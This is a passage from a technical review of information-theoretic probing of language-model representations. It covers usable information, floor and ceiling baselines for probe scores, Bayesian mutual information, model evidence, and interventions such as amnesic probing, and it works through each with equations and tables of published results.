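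With confidence as the baseline, a linear probe showed no gain in any of 600 tests, but a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units showed a gain in 308. The cause was the rule for when to stop training. The software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used log loss and the Brier score. Probes with the same accuracy can have very different cross-entropies, as in the toy language. The squaring example cannot explain the gains, because a simple logistic function of confidence had generated the labels.

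To isolate the effect, Liang and colleagues trained each probe for 100 passes over the data, then selected one version by accuracy and another by log loss. Selecting by accuracy produced false gains in 50 of 120 tests, while selecting by log loss produced none. The apparent gain came mostly from an undertrained baseline. The baseline selected by accuracy had trained for an average of 18 passes, compared with 56 for the one selected by log loss. Its log loss was 0.0264 nats above that of the true probabilities, compared with 0.0007 nats when selected by log loss. A second implementation showed the same contrast, even when random noise replaced the routing signals.

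Selecting by log loss removed the false gains but did not make the comparison sensitive. When Liang and colleagues added a real signal of about 0.005 nats, the corrected comparison missed it in all 40 trials, while a conditional permutation test detected it in 21. This test repeatedly reassigns the routing signals among examples, using an estimate of how routing depends on the outputs, and retrains the probe each time. If the real assignment gives a larger gain than nearly all of the reassignments, the routing signals probably carry extra information. But the result depends on how good the estimate is. On the real labels, the test found evidence of extra information in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and output summary, and four of those 12 findings did not hold under alternative estimates.

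These experiments cover only image classification, but the lesson about when to stop training applies to any conditional probe. The definition uses the V-entropies of the best probes in the family, so an undertrained baseline inflates the estimated difference between them.

### Whether the choice of family is arbitrary

The main objection to usable information is that the choice of V is arbitrary and can determine the result, as it does for the pair of binary numbers. Xu and colleagues found the same dependence in research on fairness, where developers train features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a neural network. On three standard datasets, one family of networks could often recover the attribute from features that hid it well from another family.

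Hewitt and colleagues reply that V is a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property, so changing V changes the hypothesis being tested. They cite a 2019 proposal by Hewitt and Manning that squared distances between word vectors, after a linear transformation, match distances in a sentence's syntax tree. A researcher should choose V for reasons outside the theory, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid calling any choice of V correct.

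Another reply is that mutual information also assumes an observer, one with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers don't find it arbitrary to ask what an adversary with limited resources could learn. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information an "observer-relative" generalisation of Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats the amount of usable information as depending on both the representation and the predictor.

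These replies work when the research question specifies an observer or a form of encoding, but they do not help a researcher who picks linear probes for convenience and then reports how much information the representation contains. The family of probes must also be restricted, because the information usable by networks with a hidden layer of unlimited width is close to the mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that V-information does not measure how much data it takes to find the best probe.

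Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, studied why language models sometimes fail to use a fact stated in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. They used the model's own output layer as the observer, applying it to the vectors of each intermediate layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and recorded the probability of the answer given in the prompt.

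In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, usable information about this answer rose through some of the layers, then levelled off or fell in deeper ones. In the Llama models, it was generally higher in intermediate layers than in the last. In support of this finding, taking the answer from the best intermediate layer raised Llama2-7B's score on a set of such questions from 54.3 to 70.8. Multiplying the vectors of a chosen layer by five raised the score to 75.0. However, Yuan and colleagues chose the layer to multiply based on accuracy on validation questions, so this improvement does not test whether V-information is a good way to choose layers.

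Strictly, their family does not fit the definition, because its only member cannot ignore its input. The usable information could therefore be negative. Layers can still be compared, because the comparison needs only the differences in cross-entropy. But a rise in usable information from one layer to the next may mean only that the answer has moved into a form that the output layer can read.

### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

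A figure for usable information still needs a scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The **floor** is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the property, and the **ceiling** is how well the full input predicts it. The difference between them is the **headroom**, and a probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

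For numerical properties, Garg measures all three by R², the share of the variance explained (unrelated to the representation R). R² is closely related to V-information. If every probe in V predicts a normal distribution with variance 1/2, centered on a linear function of the representation, its cross-entropy in nats is the mean squared error plus a constant. Xu and colleagues showed that the V-information is then the variance of T times the R² of the best linear prediction.

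Garg's main test used small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ, which is not given in the input. The probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight of the evidence, and the floor used only each study's reported sampling variance. Garg had designed the data and so knew the exact floor and ceiling.

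| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on the noisier studies. The ceiling also fell, because these studies revealed less about how much their effects differed, and the probe's share of the headroom stayed about the same. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because the gain over the baseline roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31, which might suggest that the representation had deteriorated. The headroom can also shrink if the floor rises because the property comes to depend less on the hidden quantity.

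Garg then calculated floors for four well-known claims about language models, using simple features of the input text or, for the board game Othello, of the moves. The ceiling is 1 for all four. It is exact for Othello, because the moves determine the board, and an upper limit for the others. Scores for places are R², and the rest are accuracies.

| Property and model | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
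|---|---|---|---|
| Location of world places, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of New York City places, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons, Llama-2-70B | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
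| User's age, Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The spelling of a place's name predicts much of its location. The probe does considerably better than this baseline for world places, but for places in New York City its score is within the baseline's margin of error. For Othello, the baseline records who placed each disc but ignores the flips that change its colour. A linear probe beats this baseline only when it describes the discs relative to the player about to move. The conversations used for the age probe came from models instructed to play users of a given age, so the wording alone was nearly always enough to identify the age.

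A representation can score at or below the floor and still add information, because the score also falls when the representation lacks information that the baseline has. The separate comparison that Hewitt and colleagues criticised has the same problem. Garg therefore defines another version of U in which the probe also receives the baseline, but did not apply it to these published probes. The Othello comparison also mixes families, since it compares a linear probe with a floor of 0.80 from a nonlinear predictor. A linear predictor on the same features scored 0.76, still slightly above the linear probe.

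The floors for text are also a kind of usable information. Garg points out that the simple features contain, in principle, the same information as the text, so a floor measures what a limited set of predictors could learn from those features with the probe's training data. Better predictors would raise the floor and reduce the share credited to the model. Similarly, if a representation preserves its whole input, an unlimited probe would always reach the ceiling, so any shortfall would reflect the limits of the probe or its training.

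## Pimentel and Cotterell's revision for learners with limited data

Usable information depends on the best probe in a family, but a researcher with few labelled examples may never find that probe. Pimentel and Cotterell's *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the data instead of the family. It starts from the most awkward result of the 2020 paper, also led by Pimentel, that made estimating I(T;R) the goal of probing. That result was that BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about a property as the sentence does.

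### What Shannon information assumes

Entropy and mutual information are averages under the true distribution p, and they describe an observer who already knows p. Pimentel and Cotterell list three consequences that they consider at odds with machine learning:

- Data adds no information. Someone who knows how often each tag occurs learns nothing about the next word's tag from a thousand other labelled words.
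- Knowing R never increases uncertainty about T.
- Processing R never makes it more informative.

A probe starts without knowing p, so it needs the thousand words, a feature can mislead it, and a better representation can help it. Pimentel and Cotterell slightly overstate the second consequence when they take it to mean that no single data point can mislead an observer that knows p. The theorem covers only the average over R, and a particular value of R can leave even that observer less certain than before. But R can mislead a learner that doesn't know p even on average.

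### Bayesian mutual information

The learner in the new framework is a **Bayesian agent**. It consists of a set of possible probability distributions, each with its own parameters θ, and a prior p(θ) over those parameters. For a probe, θ stands for the weights. After N labelled examples, written d_N, Bayes' rule gives the agent a posterior:

p(θ | d_N) ∝ p(θ) × Πₙ q(tₙ | rₙ, θ)

The agent's **belief** is the average of all the possible predictions, weighted by this posterior:

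q(t | r, d_N) = ∫ q(t | r, θ) p(θ | d_N) dθ

It also has a belief q(t | d_N) about how common each label is, which it uses when it has no representation. The Bayesian entropy H_θ is the cross-entropy of a belief, averaged under the true distribution:

H_θ(T | R, d_N) = −Σₜ,ᵣ p(t, r) log₂ q(t | r, d_N)

**Bayesian mutual information** is then the difference between two cross-entropies:

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

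The toy language shows how it changes with data. Nouns make up 90% of the words with R = *a* and 10% of those with R = *b*, so I(T;R) is 0.531 bits. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior on each proportion, which amounts to adding one imaginary noun and one imaginary verb to its counts.

| Words seen at each value of R | Belief in "noun" at *a* | Bayesian MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0 |
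| One, a noun at *a* and a verb at *b* | 0.667 | 0.315 |
| One, a verb at *a* and a noun at *b* | 0.333 | −0.485 |
| Ten, in the true proportions | 0.833 | 0.505 |
| A hundred, in the true proportions | 0.892 | 0.531 |

The representation is the same throughout. With one unlucky word at each value, the agent would predict better if it ignored R.

### An example with independent variables

An agent's beliefs can also be wrong before it sees any data. In an example from Pimentel and Cotterell, T and R are independent, and each takes one of c values with equal probability. The agent wrongly expects them to match more often than chance. If c is 2 and the agent has seen no data, it gives each value of T a probability of 1/2 when it doesn't know R. Once it knows R, it gives 2/3 to the value that matches R and 1/3 to the other.

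| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | T and R are independent | 0 |
| Belief-based information | 1 − (−⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓) | +0.082 |
| Bayesian mutual information | 1 − (−½ log₂ ⅔ − ½ log₂ ⅓) | −0.085 |

Belief-based information, an older measure used in cognitive science, is an average under the agent's own beliefs. It is positive because R makes the agent more confident. Bayesian mutual information is an average under the true distribution, in which T matches R only half the time, so the agent's misplaced confidence lowers it.

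### How processing can help a learner

Pimentel and Cotterell prove by counterexample that Bayesian mutual information does not obey the data-processing inequality. In their counterexample, R is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean m, and the probability that T is 1 depends only on R − m. The agent knows this rule but not the value of m, so when it receives R, it must average its predictions over the means it considers possible. When it receives c(R) = R − m instead, it can predict T as well as if it knew m, so the Bayesian mutual information is higher. The ordinary mutual information stays the same because subtracting m is reversible.

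The function in this example contains a fact that the agent would otherwise have to learn from data. When the inequality fails for usable information, the function instead performs a computation that the probe family cannot. BERT may help a probe in both ways. It was trained on billions of words, so a probe that starts from its vectors does not have to learn from a small treebank which words behave alike.

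Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that Bayesian mutual information is the same from R to T as from T to R, whatever the true distribution, if and only if the agent's beliefs in the two directions obey Bayes' rule. This condition rarely matters in practice because a probe only predicts labels from representations, not representations from labels.

### When Shannon information is an upper bound

Let E_R be the fitting error of the agent's belief when it has the representation, and E₀ the error of its belief about how common each label is. Subtracting the two cross-entropies gives

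I_θ(R → T | d_N) = I(T;R) − E_R + E₀

Bayesian mutual information is therefore at most I(T;R) when E₀ is no larger than E_R, but it can exceed I(T;R) otherwise. Suppose T is a fair coin toss that is independent of R. If an agent gives heads a probability of 90% without R and 50% with it, the Bayesian mutual information is 1.737 − 1 = 0.737 bits, although I(T;R) is zero. The 0.737 bits come entirely from the agent's poor estimate of how common heads are before it sees R.

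Pimentel and Cotterell rule this out by assuming that the agent's direct estimate of the label frequencies is at least as close to the truth, in KL divergence, as the estimate it would get by averaging its predictions over all values of R. They expect this to hold when a property has few labels, because the label frequencies are then easy to estimate by counting. The assumption is least reliable after only a handful of examples, when the counts are still poor estimates.

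### What happens with unlimited data

Two further theorems give the limit of Bayesian mutual information as N grows. If the agent's prior allows the true distribution, the limit is I(T;R). If it doesn't, the limit is the usable information I_V(R → T), where V is the set of distributions the prior allows. For an agent restricted to linear probes, for example, the limit is the linearly usable information.

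Besides unlimited data, both theorems need the conditions of the versions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem they rest on, under which a posterior concentrates around a single best setting of the parameters. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) includes a non-singular Fisher information among the conditions for the second case, which means roughly that any small change in the parameters must change the predictions. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) lists deep neural networks among the models that violate this kind of condition. Even a linear probe with a softmax violates it, because adding the same vector to every tag's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing one tag's weights at zero solves the problem for a linear probe. The proofs do not cover probes with hidden layers, though the conclusion may still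 be true for them, since it requires only the predictions to converge, not the weights.

Pimentel and Cotterell regard a finite limit as an advantage over description length. The measures proposed so far behave as follows:

| Measure | Value as the labelled data grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy bound with an unrestricted probe | I(T;R) |
| Usable information | I_V(R → T) |
| Description length | Infinite if H(T \| R) is above zero |
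| Surplus over the lowest possible loss | Infinite for typical probes with continuous weights |
| Surplus over a higher target ε | Finite if the probe reaches the target |
| Bayesian mutual information | I(T;R), or I_V(R → T) if the beliefs exclude the truth |

Description length grows because encoding each additional label takes at least H(T | R) bits on average. Pimentel and Cotterell show that, for an agent whose beliefs are consistent and include the truth, the fitting error at each step equals the information that the next example provides about the true parameters. The surplus is the sum of these amounts, and it keeps growing because specifying a real-valued parameter exactly takes infinitely many bits.

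The surplus grows slowly, however. In the toy language the agent has two proportions to learn, and by a standard approximation each adds ½ log₂ N bits to the surplus. Increasing the data from a thousand words to a million therefore adds about 10 bits to the surplus and about 470,000 bits to the description length.

This contradicts Whitney and colleagues' claim that the surplus over the lowest possible loss is bounded. It does not affect the version they recommend, which uses a higher target ε. They suggest setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

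A finite limit is also not clearly an advantage when the aim is to measure ease of extraction. For an agent whose beliefs include the truth, the limit is the same for all representations that preserve the whole sentence, whereas the surplus above a target measures how hard the learning was. Pimentel and Cotterell accept that the limit is uninformative and look instead at how fast the curve rises towards it.

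### The experiments

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted such curves for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, using Universal Dependencies treebanks. They compared BERT and fastText with fixed random vectors. For English, they also included RoBERTa and ALBERT.

For each task, Pimentel and Cotterell did 50 runs, increasing the training set by a roughly constant factor from a single example to the full treebank. For each run, they chose a random probe architecture with up to two hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units per layer and a dropout rate of up to 0.5, and trained it on every representation. They calculated the belief without a representation by counting labels and adding one to each count.

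In English, ALBERT made more information available than the other contextual models. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT and fastText were about equally informative about parts of speech. Random vectors needed much more data before their information could be extracted, but in English they came close to fastText once there was enough. This fits the theory, since both are look-up tables that carry the same mutual information.

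With very few examples, the BERT-type models' vectors had negative Bayesian mutual information about English dependency labels. A learner would have done better to ignore the vectors and guess from the label frequencies. FastText's stayed positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the difference to overfitting, which is easy with long vectors and a weak prior. A negative estimate of ordinary mutual information would count as a failure of the probe, but a negative Bayesian value shows what a learner can do with a small dataset.

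The part-of-speech curves seemed close to levelling off in every language except Marathi, while the dependency-label curves were still rising at the full size of the treebanks. Tagging is easy with a whole treebank, but the early part of its curves shows clear differences between the representations with only a few dozen words. This counters the claim in *Pareto Probing* that tagging is too easy to be informative.

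The amount of data and the probe both changed from run to run, so a rise or fall between neighbouring points on a curve can come from either. The curve's overall shape is therefore more reliable than its details.

### Dependence on the prior and the approximation

A Bayesian agent's results depend on its prior, most of all when it has little data, which is when the method is supposed to be most useful. Pimentel and Cotterell gave every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. They used the single most probable setting of the weights instead of averaging over the posterior, because that average has no closed form for a neural network. The probe in their experiments is therefore an ordinary regularised network, not a full Bayesian agent.

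A probe with one weight shows how much each choice matters. Suppose that half the words with R = *a* are nouns and half are verbs, and that the learner has seen one such word, a noun. The probe gives the next such word a probability σ(w) of being a noun, where σ is the logistic function and w is the weight.

| Prior standard deviation | Method | Probability of "noun" | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
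| 10 | Most probable weight | 0.97 | 2.47 |
| 10 | Full posterior | 0.92 | 1.89 |
| 1 | Most probable weight | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 1 | Full posterior | 0.59 | 1.02 |

A learner that predicted a probability of 0.5 would need 1 bit. With the wide prior, one word is enough to make the probe almost certain, and the point estimate makes this overconfidence worse. The narrow prior nearly removes the overconfidence under either method. The negative values for BERT-type models may therefore reflect the prior and the point estimate as much as the vectors. A prior of fixed width also affects representations differently if their values differ in scale, because the same weights produce more extreme predictions from larger inputs.

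Pimentel and Cotterell's framework still requires a choice of probe, because an agent needs a set of possible distributions and in practice the probe's architecture determines that set. They argue that ease of extraction should depend on how much the learner knows about the task rather than on the probe's complexity, and they call a restriction to linear probes arbitrary. The framework does add an explicit role for the amount of data.

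Later researchers took up different parts of this revision. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) uses Bayesian mutual information with increasingly large datasets to study networks that process graphs. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) returns to usable information as the quantity a probe should measure.

### Scoring representations by Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, also start from a Bayesian learner but score it over the whole course of learning. In their view, people want pretrained representations because they let a model learn a task from fewer examples, so probing should measure how well a representation prepares a learner for the task. They call this the representation's inductive bias.

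Their score is the **model evidence**, the probability that a probe with weights drawn at random from its prior would produce all the correct labels:

evidence = ∫ p(θ) Πₙ q(tₙ | rₙ, θ) dθ

The evidence is highest for a probe just flexible enough for the task. A probe that is too simple gives the correct labels a low probability under any weights, and one that is too flexible can produce so many labellings that it gives each of them little probability. For each representation, Immer and colleagues search over linear probes, probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and different strengths of weight decay. They keep the combination with the highest evidence, so two representations may be compared using different probes.

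Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, write the logarithm of the evidence as a sum over the examples, each predicted from the ones before it:

log₂ evidence = Σₙ log₂ q(tₙ | rₙ, dₙ₋₁)

The negative of this quantity is the length of an online code that sends one label at a time and uses a Bayesian learner as the probe. The Bayesian entropy H_θ(T | R, d_N), by contrast, describes the learner only after it has seen N examples.

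### What the evidence favoured

Immer and colleagues applied the method to 28 tasks. Most involved single words or dependency labels in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese, and four involved English sentences or passages.

FastText had higher evidence than multilingual BERT for verb tense, and for every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText benefits from Turkish grammar because the model builds vectors from pieces of words, and Turkish strings suffixes together. The Turkish results agree with the 2020 experiments, where fastText had the lower cross-entropy on Turkish parts of speech. BERT did better on grammatical case in the other languages and on dependency labels in all of them. T5, a later language model, came first on all four sentence tasks. On two of those, BoolQ and RTE, the evidence was barely above that for random vectors, so the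 probes probably did little more than guess the most common answer.

Except with the random baseline, probes with at least one hidden layer usually performed best on the word-level and dependency tasks. Linear probes could also overfit. In German part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe trained with too little weight decay on BERT representations did much better on its training words than on new ones.

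In Immer and colleagues' experiments, random vectors never beat pretrained ones, which they present as a solution to an old problem in probing. But they drew a new random vector for every example, and such vectors cannot help predict a new label. They did not test untrained networks like Hewitt and Liang's, which were the difficult baselines in earlier work and preserve a good deal of information about the words. Their closest baseline, a fixed random vector for each word, scored above the vectors drawn for each example, as it should.

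### Objections to the evidence

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't measure how well a trained model will predict new data. The first few predictions count as much as the last few, so a model that starts badly and then learns quickly can have low evidence and still end up better than other models. They recommend dropping the early terms from the sum. However, a score for how easily a property can be learned should include those terms. The problem is that they also depend most on the prior.

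They also object that researchers who choose the prior by maximising the evidence can overfit, in the extreme case by picking a prior that already contains the answers. This objection applies more directly, but the priors of Immer and colleagues leave little room for such overfitting. All are centred on zero, and in the main experiments only their widths vary, with one width for each layer's weights and one for its biases.

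The evidence is also too hard to calculate exactly for a neural probe. Immer and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. Lotfi and colleagues object that a network's posterior has many separate peaks and the approximation covers only one. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same criticism but describes the evidence as a reasonable guide to performance on new data, particularly when each layer has its own prior width, as in Immer and colleagues' work.

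The missing peaks matter when comparing probes of different depth. Reordering the 100 units of a hidden layer, or flipping the signs of the weights into and out of any unit, leaves this kind of probe's predictions unchanged. Each peak therefore has up to 100! × 2¹⁰⁰ identical copies, and counting only one of them can understate the evidence for a probe with one hidden layer by as much as 625 bits, or about 0.06 bits per label over 10,000 labels. This error favours linear probes, so it cannot explain why probes with hidden layers usually won.

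## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A short code or a steep learning curve shows that a learner can easily obtain a property from a representation. But the researcher trains that learner outside the model. Many people who probe a model want to know about the model itself, for example whether BERT relies on parts of speech when it fills in a hidden word.

### Encoded, extractable and used

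The statement that a model "knows" a word's part of speech can mean any of the following:

- R carries information about T, so I(T;R) is above zero.
- A probe of some specified kind can extract that information.
- The model relies on it, so its output would change if the later layers no longer had it.

The second claim implies the first, but neither implies the third. Suppose a researcher takes two copies of BERT and leaves the first six layers of both unchanged. She retrains the later layers of one copy to tag parts of speech and those of the other to count the words in the sentence. Both copies still compute identical vectors at the sixth layer, so they have the same I(T;R), usable information, description length, selectivity and every other quantity that depends only on T, R and the choice of probe. Yet only the first copy needs part-of-speech information for its task. The copies differ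 in the weights of their later layers, which no measurement of T and R takes into account.

Such a measurement can sometimes show that the model does not use T. If R is everything the later layers receive and I(T;R) is zero, the output is independent of T. This conclusion does not follow when R is a single word's vector, because two vectors can each carry no information about T and still determine it together, like the two binary numbers in the earlier example. It also requires the true value of I(T;R) to be zero, which a probe's failure cannot establish.

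Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws a similar distinction in philosophy. He proposes four conditions that together are enough for a system's internal state to represent a feature:

1. The state carries mutual information about the feature.
2. The system itself can exploit this information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
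4. The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. A probe's score is evidence about whether a system's state carries some information. It is evidence about whether the system uses that information only if the system could do what the probe does. Yetman expects researchers to test for use by altering the state and checking whether behaviour changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content.

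### Properties that the training task did not need

Early probing studies often assumed that a network encodes a property because its task requires it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this assumption with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this control dataset, so it could not help a network choose between the three answers. They built one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equal numbers of ordinary pairs.

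They then froze each network and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units to predict the property from the network's sentence vectors. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probe's training and test sentences shared none of the words that reveal the property, such as the main verbs, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. In each cell, the first number is the probe's accuracy on the network with ordinary training, and the second is its accuracy on the network trained on the control dataset.

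| Network | Tense (%) | Subject number (%) | Object number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

On average, making the property useless for the task lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

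Most of the information came from the pretrained GloVe vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the recurrent network that averages its states. Even with random vectors and matched amounts of data, ordinary training and training on the control dataset gave nearly the same accuracy, 63.8% and 63.1%.

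They also made an artificial task from strings of letters, where the answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks did the task about as well but retained less information about the *c*, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task doesn't require.

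These experiments show that a network can encode a property it didn't need for its training task, but they don't directly show that the trained network ignores the property. A network trained only on past-tense verbs didn't need to rely on tense, but nothing in its training made it insensitive to tense either, so its answers might change on present-tense sentences. To test whether the network uses a property, a researcher has to change the representation and observe whether the network's answers change.

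### Removing a property and watching the behaviour

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. Their method trains a linear probe to predict a property, finds the directions in the vectors that the probe relies on, and removes them by projection. For a single direction w of length 1, the projection is

R′ = R − (R · w) w

It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the process, called iterative nullspace projection, until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, it passes the altered vectors to BERT's own output layer, which predicts the word at each position.

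Removing directions can do damage whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer when the input contained the word to be predicted. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
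|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest evidence of use. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer, which restored the accuracy. In a similar experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words from context. Removing part of speech lowered its accuracy much more on conjunctions (from 78% to 4%) and determiners (from 82% to 17%) than on nouns (from 43% to 34%). Without this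 information, BERT often put a noun or verb where a function word belonged.

The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, leaving only 30, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When the words were hidden, accuracy was 4.67% in both cases. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency information is important for predicting words, but this experiment provides little evidence either way.

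Phrase boundaries are a counterexample to the assumption that a model uses what a probe finds. A linear probe predicted them far better than guessing, yet BERT's accuracy rose slightly when this information was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. When input words were masked, however, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers reduced accuracy.

They also report that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance, with a Spearman coefficient of about 0.09. This claim goes beyond their evidence, because six properties are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. Even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor way to compare different properties. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label raises the correlation between the probe's accuracy and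 the fall in word accuracy to 0.77, or to 0.52 if one also subtracts the effect of random removal. Still, one property that a probe can extract but the output layer doesn't need is enough to show that extraction does not entail use.

A property can also be easiest to extract in one layer but matter most in another. When words were hidden, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could extract it accurately only towards the last layers. An intervention may instead show that a model does use a property. In his review, Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's internal states. The adjustment had little effect on the model's predictions in general but improved them on sentences that tested whether verbs agree with their subjects.

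### When ease of extraction predicts use

Probes had extracted rich linguistic structure from pretrained models, but tests of behaviour after fine-tuning suggested that the models often did not base their decisions on it. To reconcile these findings, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a model's decisions depend partly on how easily it can extract the relevant feature compared with a misleading alternative.

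Suppose the correct label depends on a target feature, and a spurious feature nearly always occurs with it in the fine-tuning data. A model can fit this data using either feature, and only sentences that have the spurious feature without the target show which one it uses. Lovering and colleagues used Voita and Titov's description length to measure how easily each feature can be extracted from the model before fine-tuning. They found that this measure correlates with whether a model's predictions follow the feature. If the target is as easy to extract as the spurious feature, the model may need few or no examples that have one without the other.

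*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to reinforcement learning fine-tuning. It computes each feature's code length from sentences that differ only in whether they have that feature. It then divides the spurious feature's code length by the target's, so a ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to extract. For versions of GPT-2 prepared for six sentiment tasks, the ratios ranged from 0.19 (171/907) to 5.64 (897/159).

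This is compatible with the argument about the two copies of BERT. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained vectors, much as a probe does, so a measure of how easily a probe learns a feature should help predict whether fine-tuning will pick it up. The measure does not show which features a finished model's existing layers use. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. One could test this by first training the model on another task to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the fine-tuned model relies on it more.

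*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) turns the idea into a theory of which features a learner will use with a given amount of data. An image classifier may, for example, identify a bird by the water behind it, which fails when the bird is on land. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 20 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a rule based on the bird takes 200 bits and leaves 0.1. The total code lengths for n labels are then 20 + 0.5n and 200 + 0.1n. The background rule gives the shorter code until n reaches 450, after which the bird rule does. In tests on partly artificial datasets, the theory predicted how learners behaved when such a shortcut stopped working.

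### Giving the probe the component's architecture

Amnesic probing tests what information a model uses. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) addresses the intermediate question of how much information a component of the model could extract from the vectors it receives. A probe that measures this should have exactly the same architecture as the component. In terms of usable information, the family V is then the set of functions that the component could compute with some setting of its weights.

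Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that can look at several words at once. An attention head has two weight matrices, K and Q, and computes a score for each pair of words i and j:

score(i, j) = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

A softmax turns each word's scores into attention weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The **attentional probe** does the same with new matrices, which a researcher trains to predict the sentence's dependency tree. The probability of a tree T is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees:

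q(T | R) = Π wᵢⱼ / Σ (the same product for every possible tree)

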